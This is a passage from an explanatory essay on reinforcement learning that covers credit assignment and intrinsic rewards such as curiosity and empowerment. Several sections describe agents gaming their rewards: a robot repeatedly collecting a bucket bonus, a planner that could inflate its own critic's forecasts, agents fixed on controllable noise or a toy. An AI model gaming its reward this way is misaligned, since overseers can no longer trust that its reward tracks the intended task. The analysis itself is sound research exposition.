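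A large enough bonus distorts the option. If the stopping value of the doorway were 100 instead of 1, the direct route would be worth 90.3 and the detour 89.5, so the robot would learn to walk across the wet varnish. Sutton and colleagues found the same effect in their two-room grid. With a bonus weight of 1, the option avoided the costly region. With 10, its behaviour was in between, and with 100, it took the shortest path straight through the region.

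However, the robot uses the bonus only to train the option. To decide whether to use the option, it consults the model, which predicts the ordinary reward on the way and where the trip will end. It would expect to lose 2.91 points on the varnish to reach a doorway worth 0.2 on an ordinary day, so it would choose something else. The grid planner behaved this way. With the bonus weight at 100, it lost most of the speed that a better option would have given it, but it still found the best policy. The 5 points for the bucket did more harm because they were part of the reward the robot was maximising, so it had no higher standard by which to reject them.

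When the drinks machine moves and the robot finds no cans in the kitchen, its forecast for the kitchen should fall, much as the forecast for the cue light fell when the food stopped. The planner should then stop choosing the trip. The robot may keep practising the trip for a while, because the bonus weight reflects the kitchen's highest past value. This is partly deliberate, since the cans might come back. If the option never proves useful again, OaK's last step should remove it.

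This defence depends on several details of the design. An agent that follows each option to its stopping point may finish a trip that became pointless halfway through. When measuring the actual returns of their planner's policies, Sutton and colleagues avoided this by choosing the best option again in every state.

A wrong model is harder to deal with. If the robot's model still predicts that the trip will earn reward, the option will look useful in planning, so the rule for deleting useless options won't remove it. The robot will discover the mistake if it makes the trip, but it may keep a wrong belief about a place it seldom visits.

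The objection applies more strongly to the playroom agent than to OaK, because the playroom agent added its reward for surprise to its ordinary reward when choosing what to do. It could therefore pass up ordinary reward for a surprising event, but only until the surprise wore off.

So the objection is a good one against agents that add subgoal rewards to the reward they act on, but much weaker against agents that keep the two separate. The grid experiments give only limited support for the claim that it is weaker against the second kind of agent, because the goal and the penalised region never moved, so no subgoal could become obsolete. A more direct test would let an agent build its options, then move the goal and count the steps the agent wasted on the old options.

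## Can an agent learn how to assign credit?

An agent whose goal has moved has to work out what caused its wasted trips. Suppose the can-collecting robot visits the kitchen, finds no cans and runs out of power on the way back. Temporal credit assignment means working out which decision was the mistake. It may have been setting out at all, or taking a long detour twenty steps later. Structural credit assignment means working out which part of the robot was at fault. Its model may have predicted cans that weren't there, or the model may have been fine and the steering poor.

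The reward of −3 for a flat battery settles neither matter. The robot also needs a procedure for turning that number into changes to itself, such as the temporal-difference update, and engineers normally write this procedure as well as the reward. If an agent could learn the procedure instead, it would have built more of its own means of judging what it does, but it might still not have built its criterion. Wörgötter's *Actor-Critic Models of Animal Control* treats deciding where to place the rewards as a separate problem from tracing them back to earlier actions.

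### The bucket brigade

In the 1970s the American computer scientist John Holland began work on classifier systems, which are programs made of many small rules of the form "in this situation, do that". Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes how such rules can share out credit by paying one another. Each rule has a strength, which estimates how useful it has been. When several rules fit the situation, each makes a bid:

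bid = c × specificity × strength

Specificity is the number of details a rule's condition requires, and c is a small constant such as 1/8. The rules with the highest bids act, and each transfers its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. When the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment share it.

Suppose three rules take the robot from the corridor to a can. Approach moves it to the kitchen door, Enter takes it inside, and Grab picks up the can, for a reward of 20. Each rule starts with a strength of 40 and bids a quarter of it. On the first pass, Approach loses its bid of 10, which goes to no other rule because none came before it, and gains 10 from Enter. Enter loses 10 to Approach and gains 10 from Grab. Grab loses 10 to Enter but gains 20 from the environment, so only Grab ends the pass stronger than it began.

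| After pass | Approach | Enter | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 46.3 | 63.1 |
| 4 | 42.0 | 50.5 | 67.3 |
| Limit | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Credit moves back by one rule on each pass, so Approach gains nothing until the third pass. In the limit, every rule gives 20 and receives 20. The method needs no record of past events, because each transfer involves only rules that act one after the other.

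The drawback is that credit spreads slowly. As Holland says, it takes about n repetitions to reach a rule that acts n steps before the payoff. He suggests adding a general rule, such as "going home", that stays active throughout a plan. Because this rule is active at the payoff, it gains strength immediately. The next time the plan's first rule acts, the general rule passes some of that strength to it. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, was still concerned that long sequences might get too little reinforcement, and proposed hierarchies of behaviour that would keep every chain short.

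### How a useless rule collects payment

We can add a rule called Chime, which makes the robot play a tune in the corridor. Chime sends the same message as Approach but doesn't move the robot. Enter acts only if the robot is at the door and another rule has sent Enter a message.

If Chime acts without Approach, the robot isn't at the door and Enter can't act. Chime gives up 10 units of strength and receives none, so its strength falls from 40 to 30, then to 22.5, and other rules soon outbid it. Holland uses a case like this to show that the bucket brigade drains strength from parasitic rules.

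He mentions but leaves aside a harder case, in which the useful rule and the useless one are active together. Suppose Chime becomes active after the three strengths have settled at 80. Approach moves the robot to the door, Approach and Chime both send the message, and Enter's payment of 20 is split equally between them. Approach now receives 10 instead of 20, and its strength falls towards 40. Chime's strength stays at 40, although it contributes nothing. If another rule then outbids the weakened Approach, the robot may stop reaching the kitchen.

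Demski (2019), in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, recounts that parasites were hard to get rid of and the difficulty of assigning credit split the field. Researchers in Holland's tradition, known as the Michigan style, kept giving credit to individual rules. De Jong and Smith founded the Pittsburgh style, which evolves whole sets of rules. If one set collects 12 cans in a day and another collects 9, the program copies the first. Demski compares the Michigan style to a company that promotes and fires its staff, and the Pittsburgh style to customers who choose between companies.

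In a Pittsburgh system, Chime might survive as part of a good set, but it couldn't take credit away from Approach. The drawbacks are that a day's total doesn't show which rules earned it, and the program has to run a full trial of every set. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, regarded the two styles as solving different levels of the problem and built a system, RUDI, that used both.

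Demski thinks two later inventions made the dispute obsolete. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how much the final error would change if each weight in the network changed slightly. A part that makes no difference to the result, such as Chime, gets no credit. Q-learning, a relative of the temporal-difference update, handles credit over time by learning a forecast for each action. But backpropagation needs an error to work back from, and an agent that learns by trial doesn't automatically have one.

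### Demski's gradient gap

Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy, and argues that this is much harder for actions than for predictions. If the robot predicts three cans in the kitchen and finds five, it knows that it should have predicted more. If it goes to the kitchen and collects five cans, it doesn't know whether to go there more often, because the meeting room might have had eight. It also doesn't know which of its earlier actions deserve credit for the five. So, unlike the outcome of a prediction, the outcome of an action doesn't show the learner which way to change. Demski calls this difference the gradient gap.

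He concludes that an agent has to get its direction from somewhere else. It could learn a model that predicts what other actions would have led to. Otherwise it has to rely on an assumption that somebody built in, for example that all the rewards in one game result from actions in that game.

Actor-critic learning can use a model to close the gap. One part of the agent, the critic, learns to predict future reward. The other part, the actor, chooses actions and becomes more likely to repeat those after which the predicted reward rises. The critic can learn directly from its errors because it only makes predictions. Researchers call many such methods "model-free" because they don't predict what the agent will observe, but Demski counts the critic as a simple model.

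Demski sees two obstacles to an agent learning its model and its way of acting by a single procedure. First, the agent needs a good model to judge which parts of a complex system are useful, but a good model is much of what the system was supposed to learn. Second, the predicting part seems to need protection from the acting part. If the robot's route planner could alter the critic, it might earn credit by inflating the forecast for its chosen route, much as Chime earned credit without moving the robot.

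Evolution improves creatures without any model, so it looks like an exception. Demski explains that every genome gets separate feedback through reproductive success. But as with the robots scrapped every Friday, an engineer who imitates evolution has to choose which programs survive, and the feedback comes too late for any program to learn from it.

Demski also discusses a system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which the agent's policy controls part of its own credit assignment by deciding when to evaluate recent changes. If average reward since a change is below the lifetime average, the system undoes the change. Demski calls this progress but shows how to defeat it. If the environment subtracts the time elapsed from each reward, every recent period looks worse than the past, and the system undoes good changes along with bad ones.

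### What the commenters objected

Demski labelled the later part of his argument as conjecture, and he partly conceded one objection in the comments. A commenter pointed to REINFORCE, an old algorithm with no critic. After each episode, it makes all the actions taken more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. This strengthens many useless actions, but these errors tend to cancel out over many episodes, while useful actions keep coming before higher rewards.

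Demski answered that REINFORCE depends on somebody dividing experience into episodes. The commenter then suggested a version without episodes, in which each reward strengthens all earlier actions, with older actions strengthened less. Demski first called this a fixed and rather bad model of which actions cause which rewards. On reflection he agreed that its mistakes should average out, and that the fading weights could express how much the agent cares about distant rewards. He accepted it as a plausible counterexample, though it might work only where similar situations keep recurring.

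Another commenter proposed giving each part credit according to how much worse the result would have been without it. This is a sensible definition of credit, but as Demski replied, calculating it requires rerunning the same events without that part. A robot in a real office can't do that unless it has a model to run them in.

The exchange about REINFORCE refutes the claim that every learner needs a model. It doesn't refute the broader claim, because "strengthen whatever came before a reward" is itself a credit rule, and a person wrote it before the agent learned anything. The broader claim concerns only how learning starts, so an agent that begins with a crude rule or a poor model might still use it to learn a much better one.

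### Learning to spread out a delayed reward

An agent can improve on a crude rule by learning how to divide a late reward among the steps that led to it. A network reads the record of an attempt so far and predicts the final result. The credit for each step is the change in the prediction at that step. A method called RUDDER works roughly this way.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering a can and nothing before that. The prediction is 0.2 at the start, and the robot then takes four steps:

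| Step | Prediction afterwards | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the kitchen | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Knocks the can under a table | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Retrieves the can | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Delivers it | 1 (actual result) | +0.2 |

The robot learns immediately that knocking the can was a mistake, although the attempt succeeded. The rewards add up to 0.8, the final result minus the first prediction. Any other attempt that starts from the same prediction and ends in a delivery would also receive 0.8 in total, so the robot can't increase its total by repeatedly knocking the can away and retrieving it. This makes the method safer than the hand-written bonus for filling a bucket, which the earlier robot could collect indefinitely.

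The agent now has credit for each step, all of it derived from the reward for delivery and none of it assigned by an engineer. This credit is only as good as the predictor. If the network has learned only that successful attempts usually include a tune in the corridor, it will give the robot credit for the tune.

### Credit in language-model agents

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. A model learning to solve mathematical problems may write 30,000 or more tokens (word fragments) and be rewarded only for whether its final answer is right. GRPO, a common training method, gives every token in a response the same credit. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses.

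A single reward for a whole attempt becomes less informative when the model acts as an agent that uses tools over many turns. In one set-up for repairing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and fails, dozens of good turns receive the same penalty as the bad one.

The cleanest way to assign credit is to test alternative actions. A program returns to the saved state just before a turn, lets the agent take a different action, continues in the same way and compares the final rewards. Zhang shows that if the program restores the state properly, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of how much the action mattered. The program has to restore the websites and files the agent was using, not just feed the earlier text back into the model.

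Zhang also proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent answers questions with either a search engine or a database, choosing by some condition that the log omits. It uses each tool half the time and always succeeds. There are two possibilities, among others:

| What is true | Success with search only | Success with database only | Credit for search over database |
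|---|---|---|---|
| Search always works; the database works only where the agent chose it | 100% | 50% | +½ |
| The database always works; search works only where the agent chose it | 50% | 100% | −½ |

Both produce the same log, so no method that learns from the log alone can tell them apart. This supports Demski's point about the missing alternatives. To distinguish them, the agent needs an assumption, a model or a chance to try the other tool.

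Many methods instead train a second model to score individual steps. Zhang regards these scores as stand-ins for credit unless they have been checked against real alternatives. Assigning credit is harder in teams of agents because, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), credit has to pass through roles, messages and the decisions of an orchestrator, the component that chooses whether to create more agents. A task might fail because of an agent that the orchestrator should not have created. Few papers have studied how to assign credit to orchestrators or messages.

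### A learning rule that a program discovered

Most of these methods improve one ingredient of a learning rule that people wrote. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how a program found the rule itself. The rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network called the meta-network. It takes an agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets, which are the probabilities the agent should have given to each action and the predictions it should have made. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

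Engineers usually decide what an agent predicts, such as its future reward. DiscoRL agents also output numbers with no assigned meaning, and the meta-network can train these to predict whatever helps the agent learn. Oh and colleagues found that some of these outputs predicted large rewards, or how varied the agent's choices were about to become.

The discovery process works as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it teaches nothing useful.
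2. A large population of agents learns from it, each in its own environment.
3. The program estimates how well the agents perform after learning, and how a small change in each of the meta-network's weights would have affected that performance.
4. It changes the weights to improve performance, and the cycle repeats.

This is the chain-rule calculation that Zheng and colleagues used to adjust a reward network, applied here to the learning rule.

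Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They report that it matched or beat the best existing methods on several demanding benchmarks. They tested it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments not used to discover it. They then added these collections to the training set to discover a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules performed well in new environments, including some with very different observations and actions. Lehman (2025) notes in a commentary, *AI that develops its own algorithms*, that performance improved with the number of distinct training environments.

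That breadth was expensive. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, discovering Disco103 took 2,048 specialised processor cores 60 hours. Gaspard repeated the discovery process on a much smaller budget, using 16 artificial games generated by random networks, and tested the resulting rule, GREMLIN, on six games that people had designed. These are the average scores of new agents after 4 million steps, where higher is better:

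| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN (hand-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six games, so the discovery process had clearly improved the rule. But DQN, a standard method, beat GREMLIN on all six and Disco103 on four. The test conditions were quite different from those DiscoRL was made for, because Gaspard used small networks, gave them the Atari machine's memory instead of the screen, and trained them for far fewer steps. Still, the results suggest that a discovered rule's advantage depends on the setting.

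When agents learn together, the team's progress can hide a decline in one agent's own ability. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when Luo and Li put the trained agent back with its partner's original, untrained policy, it scored 0.12 lower than before training. With eight times as much training, however, Disco103 overtook a hand-written method designed for teams.

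### Does the agent still need a criterion?

DiscoRL depends on reward at both levels. The meta-network takes rewards as input while an agent learns, and the discovery process adjusts the meta-network so that agents collect more reward. Oh and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule for learning from reward, but only within the agent's lifetime, since the meta-network itself learned by a procedure that people wrote.

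Gaspard's artificial games show how separate the learning rule is from the criterion. In each game, a random network picked an action for every state, and the agent lost half a point whenever it chose a different one. A second random network added or subtracted up to half a point for the state that followed. These rewards were arbitrary, yet a rule discovered on the games helped new agents land a simulated spacecraft. Skill at assigning credit can evidently carry over from one criterion to another, whether or not either is worth pursuing.

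The field's vocabulary can obscure the difference between learning from reward and setting what to reward. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues describe an algorithm that "discovers its own objective". By "objective" they mean something like the formula that Q-learning uses to correct its forecasts, which is a way of learning from reward. Similarly, the learned rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) takes as input only an agent's own experience and its payoff matrix, but the matrix already specifies what each outcome is worth to the agent.

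A defender of self-built criteria could reply that the boundary isn't so sharp. The meta-network's targets depend on the agent's predictions as well as its rewards, so a discovered rule could in principle push an agent towards unfamiliar rooms before any reward had arrived. The agent would then behave as if it were rewarded for exploring, though no engineer had written such a reward. That seems right, so learned credit rules can contain something like motives. But such a motive would have lasted through training because it raised the agents' scores, so it would have the same standing as the reward for opening empty boxes that Singh and colleagues found by search.

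Wörgötter goes further and tries to do without reward. A robot starts with a built-in reflex to back away whenever its touch sensor meets an obstacle. Its range finder detects the obstacle slightly earlier, and the learning rule strengthens the link between this early signal and the reflex until the robot turns away before touching anything. Learning stops once the touch sensor is no longer triggered. The rule uses no reward and never classes an outcome as good or bad. Wörgötter acknowledges, though, that the reflex contains an implicit evaluation, because it either repels the robot or attracts it. The reflex therefore serves as a criterion that the robot has before it learns anything. If engineers had wired the touch sensor to drive the robot forwards, the same rule would presumably have taught it to head for obstacles sooner.

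## Can curiosity or the pursuit of control replace a given reward?

Wörgötter's reflex responds only to obstacles, and the office robot's reward depends mainly on cans. Some researchers hope to find a standard that would suit any environment because it doesn't refer to anything specific in it. An engineer could then give the same formula to an office robot and to a program that plays video games, without knowing what matters in either setting. The main candidates are a reward for learning about the world and a reward for being able to affect it. The playroom agent's reward was almost this general, but its designers had still chosen which events could count as surprising.

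### Rewards for learning

The simplest reward for curiosity is prediction error, as in the playroom. The agent has a model f that predicts the next state from the current state s and the action a. Its reward is the distance between this prediction and the state s′ that actually follows:

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖

A reward for prediction error fades as the agent learns, but some things never become predictable. An agent with this reward may watch television static indefinitely, because every new picture differs from its prediction.

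Learning progress pays the agent for reducing its error. The agent compares its model before an update, f₁, with its model afterwards, f₂:

r = ‖s′ − f₁(s, a)‖ − ‖s′ − f₂(s, a)‖

Suppose the office robot can press a button that always brings the lift, or watch someone toss a fair coin. Let its error be 1 minus the probability it gave to what happened. Each press halves its error about the lift, and it already knows that the coin is fair:

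| Attempt | Lift: prediction error | Lift: learning progress | Coin: prediction error | Coin: learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0 |

After one press, a robot rewarded for prediction error will always earn more from the coin, while one rewarded for learning progress will earn more from the lift until it has nothing left to learn about it.

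In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov concludes that rewarding learning progress does not draw agents to noise. This is true of the ideal measure, but the formula above calculates both errors on the same event. If the robot shifts its forecast a tenth of the way towards each result, a toss that lands heads raises its forecast for heads from 50% to 55%. Its error on that toss falls by 0.05, so it gets a reward of 0.05 although it has learned nothing. Engineers can avoid this by comparing the two models on new tosses, where the average progress is zero. Tasks that the agent isn't ready for are harder to deal with. A robot that cannot yet grip a handle makes no progress at opening cupboards, so it gets no more reward for trying than for watching the coin.

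Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the state of the world:

r = KL(beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the robot starts in one of four corridors that look alike and gives each a probability of 1/4. It then reads a sign that identifies the corridor and gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It gains nothing from reading the sign again, or from watching static, provided that its model treats static as noise that reveals nothing about the world.

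Belikov points out that the robot can keep earning this reward just by throwing a fair die. The face on top is part of the state of the world, so the robot gains log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, from seeing the result of each throw. If the reward instead measured changes in the robot's beliefs about how dice behave, it would soon run out. This second measure is the strict definition of learning progress, which the difference between two errors only approximates.

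### A reward for control

Empowerment, which Klyubin and others proposed in 2005, pays the agent for being in states where its actions make a difference. It is defined as

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the action, S′ is the next state, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first entropy is high when many different states could come next. The second is low when knowing the action lets you predict the next state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. Empowerment is therefore the channel capacity from the agent's action to its next state, which is the most information the agent could send to someone who sees only where it ends up.

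Suppose the robot is on a grid of nine squares and can move up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. When every action has a definite result, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of different results:

| Position | Squares after one move | Empowerment | Squares after two moves | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
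| Middle of an edge | 4 | 2 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

In a corner, two of the four moves hit walls, which leaves three possible results. The robot reaches 1.58 bits only if it makes all three equally likely. If it picks its moves at random, it stays put half the time and reaches only 1.5 bits. If a conveyor belt on one square carries the robot to the same neighbouring square whichever move it chooses, empowerment there is 0. It would still be 0 if the belt carried the robot to a random square, because the robot's choice of move would not affect where it lands. For the same reason, television static that the robot can't control has no value to it.

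Looking one step ahead can miss control entirely. Suppose a staircase lamp is on when its two switches are in different positions. The robot sets one switch downstairs and the other upstairs, and only then sees the lamp. Knowing only one choice doesn't help predict whether the lamp will be on, so each choice alone is worth 0 bits, while the two together are worth 1. Looking further ahead solves this but soon takes a lot of computation, since ten moves on the grid already allow over a million sequences.

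Agents in larger worlds usually have to estimate empowerment. One way is to train a second network, q, to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The reward is then

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gave to the action. The reward is high when the action was hard to foresee and is easy to identify afterwards. A robot that moves at random in a corner earns 2 bits for reaching a neighbouring square, because the network can be certain which way it went. Hitting a wall earns only 1 bit, because the network can't tell which wall. The average is 1.5 bits, as before.

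An agent rewarded for empowerment typically fails by staying in one small place that it controls very well. If a robot can select any of a dial's 1,000 settings in one move, the dial gives it about 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as the centre of the grid. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. A robot with a notebook could earn a high reward by filling it with random symbols, and two agents could earn one by exchanging meaningless messages with predictable replies. Belikov thinks that all rewards based on information have some version of this problem, and that changing the agent alone probably cannot solve it.

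### Scarce energy and combined drives

People can't play one game forever because they have to eat, so Belikov proposes giving simulated agents an energy level that falls with every action and rises when they find food or catch prey. Food would bring no reward, but as an agent's energy ran low, its movements would become weaker and more erratic, giving it less control over what happened next. In the centre of the grid, a robot so low on power that half its moves go in a random direction has an empowerment of about 0.45 bits instead of 2. If it looks far enough ahead, it has a reason to recharge even without a reward.

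This would get the robot away from its dial, but would also give it a reason to come back with a full battery. Belikov expects a cycle of foraging, playing and returning. Scarcity might still help, because a robot that has to look for food will come across things it would otherwise never see. Rivals might also disturb the robot or take the dial, though Belikov notes that each agent might instead keep playing with its own toy.

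The other part of the proposal is to combine drives so that each makes up for the failures of the others. Belikov imagines an agent that can change the pixels of a picture. Empowerment alone would lead it to produce something like static. A reward for pictures whose parts predict one another would rule that out, but the agent might then draw the same checkerboard every time. A reward for variety between pictures would discourage this, and a penalty for each change would discourage pointless ones. Belikov concedes that the agent might still settle on barcodes. Each addition addresses a failure that a person foresaw, much as engineers kept adding constraints to the kitchen robot, and a person still has to decide how much weight each drive gets.

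Belikov plans to test agents in a world with predators, prey, a controllable toy and a source of noise, and to measure how long they spend on the toy. In one condition, low energy would not affect the agents' movements. In another, the food would stay still, because an agent might chase prey for reasons other than hunger. These experiments have no results yet, so nobody knows whether scarcity would prevent the failures.

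### Curious agents in video games

There is more evidence about prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game's score, which the researchers used only to measure how well the agents played. The researchers also removed the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal what the designer wants. For example, an agent rewarded for every moment it stays alive will score well at *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

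Most agents' scores rose as they trained. In *Breakout*, each brick they removed made the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the game restored the full wall, which they had seen many times, so they learned to keep playing. In 75% of the Atari games, the best version of curiosity beat a player that acted at random. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent did worse than the random player. In others, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the score itself.

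The results depended heavily on what the agent had to predict. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. The 75% came from agents that first learned to guess their own action from two successive pictures, and then predicted only the features that were useful for this guess. These features should leave out static, which no action affects, but they may also leave out important things that the agent can't yet influence. They also don't help when the agent itself causes the noise. Burda and colleagues built a maze with a television that the agent could control, and showed that such an agent can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

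### Which drive teaches an agent most?

A high game score is an indirect sign that a curious agent has learned something useful. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, by Keller and colleagues, tests more directly whether what the agent learned helps with later tasks. It compares 24 intrinsic rewards: nine for curiosity, four for entropy and eleven for competency, a family that includes empowerment and methods for learning distinct skills.

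Each agent explored with one of these rewards and built a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to. A separate policy then learned the set task by practising inside the model. The task's own reward trained this policy but had no influence on the exploration or the model. These were the main results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 tasks with simulated bodies, no practice in the environment itself | Many of the rewards matched an agent trained on the task |
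| Craftax, a survival game, no practice in the game itself | The best reward reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task |
| Craftax, after 500,000 steps of practice | The best reward led to a score of 15.8, against 5.9 for an agent starting from scratch |

The 15.8 came from Never Give Up, which multiplies two measures of a state's novelty, one relative to the states the agent has seen recently and the other relative to every state it has ever seen. An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. The curious agent needed far fewer steps on the task itself, but it had already taken 5 million steps exploring, so it used more in total to learn a single task. If exploration saved as many steps on every task, the curious agent would come out ahead in total steps by the second task.

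Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The top four rewards in each family averaged 83 for curiosity, 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. Keller and colleagues call these scores descriptive because they used the same results to select the top four and to score them. That selection should have favoured competency, which had eleven rewards, over entropy, which had only four, yet competency still came last.

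This is only weak evidence against empowerment as Klyubin and others defined it. The versions in the comparison look one step ahead and rely on approximations, and some leave out the search for the best mix of actions. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency methods did badly partly because information is hard to estimate from images.

In a simulated kitchen, results varied widely between tasks. After exploring, one curious agent could operate the microwave every time without practising the task. None of the 24 rewards produced an agent that could open a hinged cabinet, and only one produced an agent that had any success with the bottom burner, with a 20% success rate.

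### Agents that choose their own goals

Curiosity gives an agent reasons to explore, but an agent may learn more by pursuing a definite goal. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) describes several systems that set their own goals. Following a 2022 review by Colas and others, it treats a goal as a set of constraints the agent tries to respect. In practice, the goal is an extra input to the reward function, so one function can express many goals.

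A system called RIG compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers. It picks a point in this compressed space as its goal, and its reward is minus the distance from its current state to that point. If the goal is (3, 4) and the current state is (0, 0), the reward is −5. Moving to (3, 0) raises the reward to −4. The robot can set itself infinitely many goals this way without anyone having to list them.

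Another system, CURIOUS, uses learning progress to decide which goals to practise. Suppose the robot's success rate has risen from 20% to 50% with doors, and has stayed at 95% with drawers and at 0% with locked cupboards. The robot will practise with doors. If its success with drawers then falls to 70%, it will go back to them, because CURIOUS responds to falling as well as rising success.

A third method, Diversity Is All You Need, starts with numbered skills that have no behaviour assigned to them. A network predicts from the agent's behaviour which number it is following, and the agent earns more reward when the network gives the correct number a higher probability. The skills therefore have to become different from one another, and simulated bodies have learned to run, hop and flip this way. But the differences need not be useful. In Belikov's example, an agent at the centre of a circle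 can make its skills recognisable by taking a tiny step in a different direction for each one, without ever exploring the rest of the circle. A reward for novelty would push it outwards, which is a good argument for combining drives.

All three agents choose goals that nobody wrote down, but none of them chooses how to judge success. In RIG, a person decided that success means being close to the goal in the compressed space, and gave the agent a way of compressing images. In CURIOUS, a person also decided that a goal is worth practising when the agent's success at it is changing. These agents therefore set their own subtasks under a fixed rule, but unlike a reward for cans, that rule does not describe a job that anyone wants done.

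### Valuing interactions instead of states

*Interactional Motivation in artificial systems* (Georgeon, Marshall and Gay, 2012) describes agents that choose behaviour for its own sake and whose motivation does not depend on the state of the environment. Olivier Georgeon's online IDEAL Course, in *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, defines an interaction as something the agent tries together with the result it gets, such as biting and tasting good food. The designer gives each interaction i a number v(i), its valence, and the agent tries to bring about interactions with positive valence.

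The simplest program of this kind appears in the IDEAL Course's *Implementation*. It has two interactions, with valences −1 and +1. If it begins with the first, its mood becomes "pained" and it switches to the second. Its mood then becomes "pleased", and it repeats that interaction forever. If the designer had swapped the two valences, it would have settled on the first interaction instead.

The practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to specify which things are food. With an ordinary reward for states, she might list apples and bread, and the agent would earn nothing for eating a pear. If she instead assigns a valence to biting and tasting something good, the agent can discover pears for itself. According to the IDEAL Course, the drawback is that such an agent can hardly be programmed for a set task, and people have to train it instead.

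Georgeon's contrast with reinforcement learning is less sharp than it seems. A reward function can depend on what the agent does and observes, as it does in Bowling's theorem, so valences can serve as rewards. A good taste is also an outcome, even if the designer defines it by the agent's senses. *Artificial Interactionism* (2022), which presents a later version of the approach, makes a stronger claim about perception. It treats the agent's input as the outcome of something the agent did, and has the agent construct its picture of the world from such outcomes. If that works, the agent builds its own categories, such as "edible", but it still likes edible things because of the valences.

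### What the designer still chooses

None of these agents needed a task reward to explore or practise, but a person chose the formula or set of valences that each one used. Descriptions of the field can obscure this. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023) reports that its agent learned complex behaviour in Atari games without previously designed reward functions. But the researchers did design a reward function, which was the difference between what the agent expected and what it then saw.

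A defender of self-built criteria can reply that such a formula hardly specifies anything. Writing the formula for prediction error required no knowledge of bricks or paddles, and the *Breakout* agent learned for itself that bricks were worth hitting. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must describe every task in advance, and it is consistent with the regress argument, which sets no minimum on how much must be given.

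But a reward formula that mentions no task also doesn't favour any task. The *Breakout* agent scored points because removing bricks, which the game rewards, also happened to be surprising. Burda and colleagues suggest that this overlap may be common in games because designers are good at guiding players with a steady supply of new things. A family's kitchen isn't designed that way. A robot rewarded for prediction error might prefer dropping plates to washing them, since a plate breaks differently each time. If it were rewarded for learning progress instead, it would stop once it had learned all it could about breaking plates. If it were rewarded for empowerment, it might keep the plates whole because it could do more with them that way, but it would have no particular reason to clean them.

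## What happens when language models reward themselves?

Unlike a curious robot, a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, from which it learns a good deal about what makes an answer correct or useful. Its own judgement might therefore replace a reward that people would otherwise have to write.

### A model that marks its own answers

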